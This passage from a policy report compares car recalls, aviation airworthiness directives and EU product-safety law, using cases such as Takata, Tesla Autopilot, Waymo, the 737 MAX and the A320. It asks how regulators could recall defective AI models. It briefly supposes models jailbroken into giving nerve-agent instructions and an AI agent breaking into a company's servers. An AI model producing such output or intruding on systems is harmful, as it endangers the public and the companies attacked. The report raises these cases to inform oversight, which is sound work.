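NHTSA calculates the completion rate as follows:

completion rate = vehicles remedied / (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

If a maker recalls 100,000 cars, finds that 5,000 have been scrapped and repairs 60,000, the completion rate is 60,000 / 95,000, or 63%. According to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), the major makers had remedied 62% of the light vehicles they recalled between 2018 and 2022 by the fifth quarter of each recall. The agency relies on the makers' own counts, which it cannot verify.

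Recall completion rates fall as vehicles age. The rate was 84% when the oldest vehicle in a recall was no more than three years old, about 63% when it was four to nine, and 34% when it was ten or more. (NHTSA's summary table reverses the last two figures, but its detailed data by model year suggest that this is a mistake.) Newer cars go back to the dealer for servicing and warranty work, and the dealer usually has the first buyer's address. Older cars have often changed hands, and their owners are more likely to use an independent garage.

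Recalls also reached a smaller share of vehicles when owners had to wait a year for a remedy (roughly 50%) than when one was available within 60 days (about 80%). Some owners who cannot get a repair at first probably never try again. Others may not think the fault is serious, but NHTSA has no data on owners' circumstances or how they judge the risk. It also has little data on which types of vehicle have the lowest repair rates. For example, if Ford recalls vans and sports cars together, it does not have to report how many of each it repaired.

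The recall of Takata's airbags involved old cars and a long wait for parts. The Japanese supplier used ammonium nitrate to inflate its airbags. After years of heat and humidity, the chemical could burn too fast and burst its metal container, throwing fragments at the people in the car. The ruptures have killed at least 28 people in the United States. The recalls there covered about 67 million airbags in cars from 19 makers, far more than suppliers could replace at once. Some owners first received a new inflator of the same basic type, which would also need replacing later.

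NHTSA took over the repair schedule and sent the scarce parts first to the cars at greatest risk, based on their age and exposure to heat and humidity. Completion rates improved considerably after 2018, as makers did more to reach owners and offered incentives for repairs. Even so, Mercedes-Benz averaged a 12% completion rate for its Takata recalls, compared with 70% for its other recalls. Millions of the airbags stayed in use for years, mostly in old cars. The average model year of the unrepaired vehicles was 2007.

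### Tesla's Autopilot recall

A software fault is subject to the same law as a broken part. If it poses an unreasonable risk to safety, NHTSA requires the maker to file a recall and fix it for free. The maker may be able to send the remedy "over the air", through the car's internet connection, so owners don't have to visit a dealer.

The best-known example concerns Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes an investigation of 956 crashes. Investigators set aside all but 467, mostly because the data were insufficient or the crash was unrelated. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. In the others, the car left the road, either in slippery conditions or after the driver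 accidentally switched off the steering function. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal and involved misuse that Tesla could have foreseen.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot gave drivers great confidence but did too little to keep them attentive. It treated that mismatch as the safety problem and did not trace these crashes to a malfunction.

NHTSA discussed its concerns with Tesla in a series of meetings from October 2023, and Tesla filed a voluntary recall of 2,031,220 cars on 12 December. The recall's software update made the warnings larger and the checks on drivers' attention stricter, and it suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) shows that 90% of the cars had the update by the first report, in May 2024. By the fifth report, which is when NHTSA measures other recalls, 98.4% had it.

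The recall was a great success by the usual measure, but NHTSA opened a recall query on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the original investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) listed 20 crashes, of the same three kinds as before, involving cars that already had the update.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) listed further reasons to doubt Tesla's recall remedy. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency's engineers found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. One part of the remedy, meant to stop drivers from switching off the steering function without noticing, was off by default in cars already on the road. Drivers could turn it on or off in a menu, even while driving. Tesla had also released other updates for problems NHTSA had raised, but did not make those updates part of the recall.

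The 20 crashes do not prove that the update failed, since it may have prevented many others. To judge whether it worked, NHTSA needed to know how far people had driven with Autopilot, so it asked Tesla for the weekly mileage with and without the remedy. Completion rates don't measure whether a remedy works, because they only count installations.

### Cruise, Waymo and robotaxis

Robotaxi companies own their cars, so they don't have to persuade other owners to get recalled cars fixed. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes directly to the agency when the crashes involve automated driving or driver assistance systems. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later.

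The crash-reporting order depends on companies being candid. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of GM. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a crash. Its first reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging. Cruise later paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million, and a criminal fine of $500,000 for filing a false report. GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

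In December 2025 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its red lights were still flashing. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses, but a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so it wrongly identified some cars as being in the bus's way. Waymo had corrected every car by 17 November, more than three weeks before it filed the recall.

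Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after a recall. In January 2026, one of them stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding, according to a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus. In November, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the recall remedy, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

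In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway lanes closed for construction in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving and developed an update. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), all 3,871 affected cars received the update between 16 and 29 June.

From 1 October to 9 November, Waymo cars were involved in 11 more incidents in closed lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November. The state's motor vehicle department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed a new recall covering 4,488 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving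 Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the company was still working on the final remedy.

For now, the cars stay off freeways. Waymo took a similar step in the spring, when some of its cars slowed for flooded roads but did not stop. It limited driving in bad weather while it worked on a fix, and NHTSA recorded the restriction as an interim remedy. Restricting what a product may do is often the quickest reliable correction. An AI developer could do the same by switching off a model's access to certain tools, or by having it refuse a whole category of requests, until the developer understood the fault.

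### What would count as a defect in a model

The 1975 test for a defect refers to normal operation, which is fairly clear for a wheel but less so for a general-purpose AI model. People use the same model to write software and to ask about their medicines, and it makes some mistakes in every kind of task. If any wrong answer or jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) counted as a defect, every model would be under permanent recall.

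The Autopilot case is a closer precedent for jailbreaks than a broken wheel is. NHTSA treated foreseeable misuse as the maker's responsibility and examined whether the controls were adequate for what the system could do. A regulator could likewise ask how much skill a jailbreak takes and how much harm it makes possible. A one-sentence prompt that anyone can copy from a forum to get workable instructions for a nerve agent would clearly be a safety defect, but a jailbreak that takes an expert weeks and produces only insults would hardly be one.

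Cases between those extremes would be hard to decide consistently. Car makers must also recall vehicles that fail to meet a federal standard, and such a failure is usually easier to establish than a defect. General-purpose models have no comparable set of technical standards. A regulator could hold developers to the safeguards they promise in their own frameworks, but then a company that promised less would have fewer violations.

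A product with a good overall record can still have a defect. Waymo says its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do, and its safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but the company still decided to recall its software in 2025. Similarly, a chatbot might give better medical advice than most websites and still need correction if it regularly got the dose of one drug wrong.

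The regulator would also have to decide how broadly to define the defect. Waymo's 2025 recall addressed one cause, the software concluding that the car was blocking the bus. The remote assistant's mistake caused the same dangerous result in a different way. An AI developer could likewise block one jailbreak while users obtained the same instructions with a different prompt. That would fix the defect if it were defined as the particular prompt, but not if it were defined as the model giving out the instructions. The broader definition protects the public better, though it may set a standard that no developer can yet meet.

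### Which versions a finding covers

A vehicle recall applies to a defined group of products. The school bus recall covered software released from 20 August 2025 until the corrected release of 5 November. Waymo's construction-zone recall, filed in July 2026, covered its fifth-generation driving system, and the November one covered the fifth and sixth. The company had to file again to extend the recall to the newer system.

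If an engineering analysis took 18 months, which is NHTSA's target, many AI models would be out of use before it finished, and a finding limited to one version would then be obsolete. A regulator could instead presume that later models with similar training or safeguards have the same defect, and let the developer rebut this with test results. The presumption would sometimes be wrong, because retraining can remove a fault. But the developer can run the tests far more cheaply than an outsider can, and the presumption would give it good reason to run them before release.

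GM improved a part without changing its part number, which delayed the discovery of the fault. A developer that adjusted a filter without recording the change could mislead investigators in the same way. Developers also have to keep the old version available for testing, even if the public can no longer use it.

Updates can remove defects, but they can also create them, as Waymo's August 2025 release did. Testing only the reported fault would miss a new defect, so a regulator would want the developer to repeat its wider safety tests after each correction.

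A developer can correct a hosted model for nearly everyone at once, but some business customers build their products on a fixed version and choose when to move to a new one. If the correction is optional, customers who stay on the old version remain exposed, like the Tesla drivers who never turned on the new setting. Once others have copied a model's weights, even a partial recall achieves little, because anyone who wants the dangerous behaviour can keep the old copy.

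### When the first failure could be very large

Self-certification followed by recall lets some defects reach the public and corrects them once evidence accumulates. This approach depends on each failure being small. If a fault in a car kills one person a month and investigators need two years to establish the defect and correct it, about 24 people die, and halving the delay would save 12 of them. But if a fault in an AI model causes no harm for two years and then a single disaster that kills 10,000 people, there would be no reports of harm before the disaster, so a faster recall would save none of them.

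A recall can happen before anyone is injured. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents that led to its November recall, but the danger was obvious. An AI regulator could similarly act when a model's safeguards fail a test, before anyone has used the weakness to cause harm. This would catch many dangerous faults, but only if someone had run the right test and the developer had to report the result.

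Staged release can also limit the damage. Waymo installed its school bus update over 12 days, and an AI developer can offer a new model to a small share of users first. This is a good way to find common faults, but, as with drug trials, it will probably miss very rare ones. A trial among cooperative users may also reveal little about what a skilled attacker could do.

Car makers can certify their own products partly because the standards set measurable requirements, such as a maximum stopping distance, and NHTSA can buy the car and repeat the test. Researchers have no agreed test for whether a model would give decisive help to someone planning a biological attack, so a developer's certificate would rest largely on its own judgement. If a single failure could be catastrophic, someone independent would need to examine that judgement before release, whereas NHTSA began to examine Tesla's judgement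 on the day the Cybercab went into service.

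## How airworthiness directives correct every aircraft of one design

A government authority approves an airliner's design before passengers fly in it, an independent examination that American vehicle regulation lacks. If a dangerous fault appears later, the authority can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, modify or restrict every aircraft, engine or part of that design. In November 2025, airlines corrected nearly all of about 6,000 Airbus jets within days of such an order. In November 2018, a directive issued after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed left dangerous software in place, and a second 737 MAX crashed four months later.

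### Approving a design and reporting its faults

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. To get one, the maker must show through tests and analysis that the design meets the airworthiness standards. The maker needs a separate approval to produce the aircraft. Each finished aircraft also needs its own certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in condition to fly safely. Later design changes, including changes to flight-control software, also need approval.

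Williams and Scurrell cite aviation as an industry that rejects self-attestation by manufacturers. Aviation law broadly does, but in practice the FAA lets a manufacturer's own engineers do much of the checking on the agency's behalf.

The company that holds the type certificate must keep reporting faults after the aircraft enter service. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* lists 13 kinds of occurrence, such as fires, engine failures and flight-control faults that interfere with normal control. The holder must report any failure or defect that it determines has caused one of these, and any defect that could cause one. It has 24 hours to do so, compared with five working days for a car maker. As with cars, however, this period begins only when the company has made its determination, so a company can delay its report by avoiding a decision,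 as GM did with its ignition switch.

The FAA's *AC 21-9B* (2010) lists reporting duties for airlines and repair stations as well as for manufacturers, so the FAA can learn of a fault even if the manufacturer is slow to report it.

Those reports mostly concern equipment. To learn about human error, the FAA also funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the space agency NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA accounts of mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing what it has learned. The FAA generally may not use a report to punish the person who sent it. If someone broke a rule by accident and reported it within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty as well. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A pilot who misread a confusing chart and flew too close to another aircraft therefore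 has a good reason to report the mistake, and the publisher can correct the chart before it contributes to a fatal accident. Like reports of drug reactions, these accounts are voluntary, so they cannot show how often a mistake occurs.

### What a directive requires

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA must find that a product has an unsafe condition and that other products of the same design are likely to have or develop it before it issues a directive.

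The condition can be unsafe even if nobody has been hurt. The requirement about other products separates a fault in the design from a fault in one aircraft. If a mechanic leaves a spanner inside a wing, that aircraft is dangerous, but others of the same design are probably fine. If a bracket cracks because the designers made it too thin, the others will probably crack too, and the FAA can act before they do. In vehicle law, by contrast, investigators usually look for a significant number of failures.

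A directive typically has four main parts.

- Applicability: the models it covers, sometimes narrowed to certain serial numbers or equipment. It applies even if an owner has modified the aircraft in the area concerned.
- Action: an inspection, a repair, a replacement part or a limit on how crews may fly the aircraft.
- Deadline: a date, or a number of flights or flying hours. In the most urgent cases, operators must act before the next flight.
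- Alternatives: anyone may propose another way to deal with the danger, but may use it only if the FAA agrees that it is safe enough.

The FAA normally publishes a proposal and invites comments before issuing a directive. In an emergency, it sends the directive straight to the owners and operators it knows of, and asks for comments only when it later publishes the directive in the Federal Register, as the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* explains.

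Whoever operates the aircraft must comply with the directive, and each flight without the required work is a separate violation. An airline that flew one jet five times a day for 30 days after the deadline would commit 150 violations. Licensed mechanics or approved repair stations record the work, and FAA inspectors can check the records. By contrast, the owner of a recalled car can usually keep driving it legally without the repair, which is one reason so many recalled cars stay unrepaired.

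### Relying on the state of design

Airlines fly the same models all over the world, and it would be wasteful for every country to investigate every fault itself. The authority of the "state of design", which regulates the organisation responsible for the design, therefore leads the investigation. It knows the design best and has access to the maker's data. For Boeing this authority is the FAA, and for Airbus it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). When the authority finds an unsafe condition, it notifies the authorities of other countries, which usually issue matching orders.

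In *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the FAA adopted EASA's 2025 order on the A320 family by reference, with a few adjustments, such as leaving out a model it had never certified. The FAA still had to determine for itself that the condition was likely to exist in other aircraft of the design. National authorities can also act before the state of design does, as many did with the 737 MAX.

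### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing had assumed that pilots did not need to know MCAS existed. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on this flight that sensor's readings were wrong. The software activated more than 20 times before the pilots lost control, according to FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*.

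Nine days after the crash, the FAA sent operators *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018). Based on Boeing's analysis, it warned that one faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands and possibly a crash. AVweb's *Emergency AD Issued On B737 Max* reported that airlines had three days to add instructions to their flight manuals but could keep flying the aircraft. The instructions pointed crews to an existing procedure for switching off the electric motor that moves the horizontal tail. The directive did not name MCAS or require any change to its software.

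The FAA then estimated the remaining risk. In an analysis completed in December 2018, it predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody changed the system, which works out at roughly one every two or three years. The estimate covered a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). The agency's head, Steve Dickson, later defended the decision not to ground the aircraft at that point. The FAA had believed the emergency directive was enough for the time being, Aerospace America reported.

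The FAA had also concluded that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If crashes rise in proportion to the share of crews who fail to react, assuming 90 out of 100 instead would have raised the FAA's prediction from 15 crashes to 150.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. At the FAA's estimated rate of one crash every two and a half years, the chance of another within about three months of the analysis would have been roughly 10%, even with all 4,800 aircraft in service. Fewer than 400 were flying at the time. The crash strongly suggests, though it cannot prove, that the risk was much higher than the FAA thought.

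The directive covered the right aircraft and arrived quickly, but it left the fault in place and relied on pilots to overcome it. Boeing had evidence that this was unsafe. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a simulator test in 2012 in which one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not share this with the FAA. The Transportation Department's inspector general, DOT OIG, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor, as the procedure required, but at their speed they could not move the tail by hand. (American and Ethiopian investigators disagreed about how far the crew's own handling contributed.)

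Some FAA officials also seem to have forgotten that, to issue the directive, the agency had to conclude that the danger was likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. In February 2019, its head of aviation safety told members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one off" and blamed poor performance by the pilots.

China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, EASA grounded it a day later, and the FAA followed on 13 March. The FAA had waited for more detailed data and had not overruled its own staff, according to a later inspector general's review described in AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. The same review found that the FAA's guidance for assessing risk after an accident was out of date and that it lacked good data on how people respond to emergencies.

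The aircraft stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. In November 2020 the FAA (2020) replaced the 2018 directive with one that required new flight-control and display software, rerouted wiring, a sensor test, revised crew procedures and a test flight of each aircraft. The new software compares readings from the two sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had marketed the 737 MAX by promising that pilots of the previous model would not need simulator training, but it now recommended the training for all of them. EASA carried out its own review and cleared the aircraft two months after the FAA.

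### The Airbus A320's flight computers

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected it after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from the French accident investigator BEA. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries and the crew diverted to Tampa.

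JetBlue traced the problem to one of the elevator aileron computers, which help control the aircraft's pitch and roll. Its mechanics replaced the unit, and the aircraft passed its tests, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. Airbus's preliminary analysis then raised a concern about the computer's software design, according to the federal record reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). This meant that thousands of other aircraft might have the same problem, which replacing one computer would not fix.

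Airbus (2025) said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depend on. But no burst of solar particles was under way at the time, so most experts consider a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely, according to SIDC's *Single event upset*. Either kind of particle can change a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory. Aircraft usually tolerate such errors because several computers do the same calculation, or because the software keeps spare copies of critical data. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, suspected that a recent update had added a function without enough such protection. He said this was a guess, and the accident investigation was still under way when he wrote in May 2026.

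The authorities acted before it finished. On 28 November, Airbus sent operators an alert, and both EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2025-0268-E* (2025) described the computer only as a possible contributing factor. But in the worst case, the fault could move the aircraft's controls hard enough to overload its structure. EASA therefore required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before an aircraft's first flight after 29 November. Airlines could fly an aircraft up to three times without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

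For most aircraft, a mechanic reinstalled the previous version of the software by cable, using a device called a data loader in the cockpit. Airbus initially estimated that this would take three hours per aircraft, and the FAA estimated the labour at $255. Some older jets needed a new computer. By 1 December, fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed work, according to Airbus (2025). Car recalls are much slower, except where the maker can send the remedy over the air.

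During the A320 recall, Airbus did not have a complete, current record of which software each aircraft was running, and its first alert did not list serial numbers, according to Aaj News' *Airbus narrows software crisis as airlines ride out A320 recall* (2025). Airlines had to work out which of their jets the alert covered, and at least one large carrier did not have enough data loaders. The Colombian airline Avianca said that more than 70% of its fleet was affected and stopped selling tickets for travel until 8 December, according to CTV News' *Europe's Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident*.

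Airbus could go back to an earlier version that the authorities had already approved and airlines had used in service. Boeing had no such option with MCAS, because it had been part of the 737 MAX since its launch. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order. It kept the ban on the faulty version but allowed airlines to install later ones that Airbus had cleared.

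### An order that covers every copy of a model

An order tied to a design suits AI models well because every copy of a model's weights is identical, whereas aircraft of the same type differ in age, wear and repairs. A jailbreak that works on one copy will generally work on any other with the same settings. A regulator that had shown one copy to be unsafe could therefore usually presume the same of every other copy.

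Two companies can run the same weights with different filters, instructions and tools, and a fault may be dangerous only in some of those combinations. The A320 order dealt with a similar problem. It covered all 2,007 American aircraft of the affected types, but only about 550 had a combination of equipment that might need work. An order for an AI model could likewise identify the weights and specify which configurations need correction.

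Companies also retrain models for their own purposes. Under aviation law, a directive still applies to a modified product, and an owner whose modification interferes with the required work must ask the authority to approve an alternative. An AI regulator could treat retrained copies the same way.

The first 737 MAX directive is a warning about temporary measures. Suppose a model sometimes gives the wrong dose of a medicine, and the regulator lets hospitals keep using it if doctors check every answer. Whether this is reasonable depends on what share of the mistakes busy doctors catch. The regulator should measure that share with ordinary doctors before relying on their checks, because a small error in the assumed share could greatly change the expected number of deaths.

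An immediate order could also be very disruptive if many organisations depended on one model, as Avianca did on one family of aircraft. Just as an airworthiness directive can allow flights without passengers, a regulator could allow narrow, supervised use of a model while its developer worked on a correction. For example, customers could retrieve their data with the model's riskier tools switched off.

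Mutual reliance between national authorities would be harder to copy for AI models. Most countries where people use frontier models don't have the developers within their borders, so they would depend on the developer's home authority to investigate and share its findings. That works only if the authority has the power to demand the developer's data and the skill to interpret it. Even then, other countries would be wise to keep the power to act first, as they did in March 2019 when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did.

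### Who would carry out the order

Airworthiness directives depend on other institutions that AI mostly lacks, though the gaps vary with how the developer released the model.

| What aviation has | Hosted by the developer | Run by a customer or cloud partner | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered operators | The developer is the operator and knows its account holders | Contracts identify the partner, but not always the partner's own clients | No register of holders |
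| Licensed mechanics | No licence; the developer's engineers make the change | No licence; the partner's engineers make the change | No licence; each holder decides whether to change anything |
| Certification before use | No equivalent of a type certificate, though some laws require safety documents | Usually no separate approval of the partner's configuration | No equivalent of a type certificate, and usually no check on modified copies |
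| Protected reporting of mistakes | No established equivalent | No established equivalent | No established equivalent |

The lack of a register matters least for a hosted model, because an order to one company reaches every copy on its service. When cloud partners also run the model, the regulator would need to know who holds the weights and which version each one runs. Airbus's trouble identifying the affected aircraft shows that a maker can lack this information even when it knows all its customers. The simplest solution would be to require partners to keep a current record of versions and settings and hand it over on request.

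Licensed mechanics are useful mainly because they confirm the work independently of the designer and sign for it. For hosted models, a regulator could partly replace them by sending test prompts through the ordinary service, which is far easier than inspecting thousands of aircraft. The regulator would need assurance that the developer was not giving testers a safer version than everyone else. If a cloud partner runs the model on a closed network that outsiders cannot reach, a named engineer would have to certify the correction.

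When a problem appears in a certified aircraft, the authority can compare it with the approved design and the maker's assessment of its hazards. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a similar approval process for frontier models. But approval is less reliable when it is based on poor information, as when the FAA certified the 737 MAX despite misunderstanding MCAS.

Protected reporting would be comparatively cheap to set up for developers and cloud partners. Suppose an engineer accidentally switches off a safety filter for an hour and nobody outside the company notices. If reporting the mistake could get the engineer fired or the company fined, both have reason to keep quiet, and other companies may repeat the mistake. A neutral body could collect these reports, remove the names and publish the lessons, as NASA does for aviation. It would need to exclude deliberate violations and serious harm,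 or companies could use it to escape responsibility.

People who run open-weight models could report to the same body, and researchers often publish the faults they find in these models. Both would help to detect a dangerous fault, but a regulator would not know where to send a directive to correct it, or an inspector afterwards.

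## EU product safety law and the power to recall AI models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and to fine a developer that does not comply. By early December it had not used this power, though it was considering formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. The power comes from the AI Act, which takes much of its vocabulary and procedure from EU law on ordinary goods. That older law assumes a product is an object the buyer can send back. The AI Act adapts the idea of recall to AI systems but does not define it for the models inside them.

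### Duties of manufacturers, importers and marketplaces

The General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR) of 2023 has applied since 13 December 2024. It applies to consumer products only where no more specific EU law covers the risk, according to Signature Litigation's *Regulation on general product safety*. It entirely excludes medicines and food.

Suppose a factory outside the EU makes an electric heater, and a family in Lyon buys one through an online marketplace. Before sale, the manufacturer must analyse the heater's risks, write technical documentation, and mark the heater with its name and address and a batch or serial number. The importer checks that the manufacturer has done this and adds its own name. A company inside the EU must take responsibility for the product so that the authorities have someone to contact. Each company in the chain must also be able to tell the authorities who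 supplied it and whom it supplied.

A manufacturer that has reason to believe its heater is dangerous must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it and inform consumers and the authorities, according to a summary by the European Parliament. If the heater kills or seriously injures someone, the manufacturer must notify the country where the accident happened without undue delay after learning of it. This duty covers accidents that the product caused, so the manufacturer has to judge the cause before it knows whether it must report. An American drug company does not have to do this before reporting.

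Online marketplaces must also remove a listing for a dangerous product within two working days of an authority's order. If a product is recalled, they must contact the people who bought it through their sites.

### Recall notices and remedies

The regulation, as quoted in ERA's *Recall*, defines a recall as any measure "aimed at achieving the return of a product" that consumers already have. A withdrawal is a measure to stop a product in the supply chain from reaching the market.

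The seller must directly notify every affected customer it can identify, using the customer data it holds. If it cannot reach everyone, it must publish the notice as widely as possible. The consolidated text from the European Union (2026) also requires the notice to carry the headline "Product safety recall" and tell people to stop using the product immediately. The notice may not use expressions that make the danger seem smaller, such as "precautionary", "in rare situations" or "voluntary", a word that American car makers can truthfully apply to almost any recall. It also may not mention that nobody has reported an accident.

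The company must then offer a free, effective and timely remedy. Consumers can normally choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. The company may offer only one if the others would be impossible or disproportionate. If it promises a repair and does not finish within a reasonable time, the consumer can demand a refund. The company can ask people to do the repair themselves only if they can do it easily and safely. These rules address the long wait for parts, one of the problems with American car recalls.

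The AI Act gives users no comparable choice. If a developer had to disable a hosted model, a subscriber who wanted a refund would probably have to rely on contract law, including an EU directive on digital content and services.

### Safety Gate

National authorities warn each other of dangerous products through a rapid alert system called Safety Gate. An authority that has acted against a serious risk must submit a notification within four working days. The Commission then has four working days to check the notification before passing it on. Authorities in other countries must presume the product is dangerous and report what they do about it. The Commission can itself ban or restrict a product if only EU-wide action would work.

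Authorities sent 4,671 alerts through the EU's Safety Gate system in 2025, the most since it began in 2003 and more than twice as many as in 2022 (European Commission, *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products*, 2026). They also reported 5,794 follow-up actions, 35% more than the year before. These included recalls, withdrawals, goods stopped at the border and listings removed from marketplaces (European Commission, *Increased action against dangerous products in the EU in 2025*, 2026). Cosmetics made up 36% of the alerts and toys 16%, and over half of all alerts involved chemical risks (Mazzantini, *EU report on product safety in the single market*, 2026).

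Authorities now search online shops more systematically, and Mazzantini credits digital surveillance and the help of more than 1,200 marketplaces for the rise in alerts. The rise therefore does not show that European goods have become twice as dangerous. Each alert concerns a type of product and may cover a few hundred units or a million, so the figures show how often authorities acted but not how many products were returned.

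### What national inspectors can do

The Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019 gives national authorities powers to check products covered by specific EU safety laws, such as toys and machinery. The GPSR extends most of these powers to other consumer goods. Inspectors can demand documents, enter business premises without notice, and buy samples under a false identity, then test them or take them apart. Authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw, recall or destroy a product, or to make it inoperable. If the company refuses, they can act themselves.

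The company usually gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority decides. In urgent cases the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards.

Most of these tools would work for AI. An inspector who opens an ordinary account under a false name gets the same model as any other customer, which reduces the risk that the developer shows testers a safer version. A hosted model is also easier to make inoperable than a heater.

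### Liability for software and updates

Liability law determines who pays for the harm a product has caused, which a recall does not settle. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay compensation even if the manufacturer was not negligent. National legislatures must write the directive into their own law.

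The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It can no longer do so if the defect comes from an update under its control or from its failure to supply a safety update. For example, if a company sells a robot lawnmower in 2027 and a 2029 update makes it worse at detecting children, the company cannot avoid liability by showing that the lawnmower was safe in 2027.

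A manufacturer keeps control in this sense for as long as it can supply updates, directly or through someone else. The developer of a hosted model keeps it for as long as it runs the service. The developer is not responsible if a user declines to install a safety update, so a business customer that stays on an old version may bear some of the risk.

The directive will nevertheless leave many harms from AI uncompensated. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data that they did not use professionally. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers, the company would need another legal basis for a claim. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. This exemption clearly protects a hobbyist, but lawyers could dispute whether it covers a large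 company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services.

Courts may consider a recall when deciding whether a product was defective, although a recall alone does not create a presumption that it was. A cautious company might therefore prefer to call a correction an "improvement", much as Tesla released some Autopilot updates outside its recall.

### High-risk AI systems

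The AI Act distinguishes between an AI system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and a general-purpose AI model, which developers can build into many systems. Its most detailed product rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring and border control, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts.

Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must have a plan for monitoring it after sale. The provider collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from the organisations that use it (deployers). This resembles the FDA's active surveillance of medicines.

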